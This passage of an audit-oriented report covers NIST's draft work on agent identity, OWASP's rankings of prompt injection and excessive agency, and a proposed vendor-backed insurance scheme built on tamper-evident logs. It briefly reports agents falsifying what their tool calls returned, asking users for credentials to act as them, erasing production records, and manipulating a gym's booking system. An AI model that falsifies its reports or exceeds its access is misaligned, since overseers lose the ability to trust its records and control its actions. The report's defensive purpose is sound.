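NIST has not yet set rules for agents' identities and access. A draft paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, consists largely of questions, such as whether access rules can change when an agent gains a new tool, and how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorized them. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. A post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project and plans to produce a practical guide, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments".

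NIST's advice in the meantime largely matches the earlier steps of this audit. It warns against shared passwords, long-lived keys, broad access, agents that run under a user's local account, and too many approval requests. On approvals, it cites a known attack in which criminals send someone sign-in requests until the person approves one without thinking. This is further evidence of approval fatigue, though from sign-ins rather than agents' work.

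NIST also warns that an agent can ask its user for a password during a task and then act as that user. An auditor can test for this by giving an agent a task that requires a credential it doesn't have and seeing whether it asks for one. Staff should know to refuse such requests.

The NIST project will initially cover only agents that a firm runs itself. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it wouldn't have helped the gym whose booking system a customer's agent manipulated.

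OWASP, a nonprofit community best known for its lists of software security risks, ranks dangers but does not set out an audit. In its 2026 list for applications built on language models, it moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, is still first.

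Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026) that this was the first edition to weigh experts' rankings against a large body of incident data, and that the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity supports the project, and a ranking doesn't measure how often harm occurs. But excessive agency's higher ranking is consistent with the catalogs of agent incidents, in which much of the real harm involved no attacker.

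OWASP's separate list for agents introduces "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This adds to least privilege because an agent may, for example, need permission to delete old files without needing the freedom to decide when to do it. The approval form should therefore state what the agent can do and which decisions it can make alone.

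### What an insurance claim would require

If an agent causes harm, the firm may recover little from the vendor. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under that cap, a firm that pays $500 a month could usually recover no more than $6,000.

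Hua and colleagues propose that vendors back specific promises with money:

1. The vendor makes a promise that a program can check, such as that the agent will email only people on a list. It also deposits money under an automatic contract on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that nobody can alter past entries.
2. Software records each tool call, its inputs and its reported result, along with any approval.
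3. After each record, the software sends the customer a signed checksum, which would reveal later changes to the records.
4. A customer who notices a broken promise files a claim and puts down a deposit, which discourages unfounded claims.
5. The vendor has three days to give the records to an independent verifier. If they are missing or altered, the customer wins.

Despite the name, this works more like a guarantee than ordinary insurance, since the money comes from the vendor's own reserve and the payout is fixed in advance. The customer doesn't have to prove the size of the loss, but the records must contain evidence that the agent broke the promise. If the promise requires approval, that approval must come before the action and match its exact inputs. For example, permission to send one email to Alice doesn't cover a changed message or another recipient.

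The agent's own account of what it did isn't enough. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, conducted by Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. It found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the runs that didn't. These rates rose to 79.8% and 7.4% when the agents' software recorded approvals and other security details as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 20 of which contain a violation, the original version would correctly flag about 13 runs and wrongly flag about 66. It is therefore better suited to checking a claim that a customer already has reason to make than to screening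 every run.

The system can check only what the records contain, and it depends on the vendor installing the recording software correctly. In the Replit replication, the log would record that the agent ran the tests, but might not record that the tests erased production records. The system could therefore miss a violation of a promise not to delete data without permission, while an audit could find the shared database beforehand.

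A firm can start keeping this kind of evidence without waiting for insurance. It should save tool calls, results and approvals in structured records that the agent can't change. It should also keep its own copy, or it may have to rely on the vendor's logs to make a claim against the vendor.
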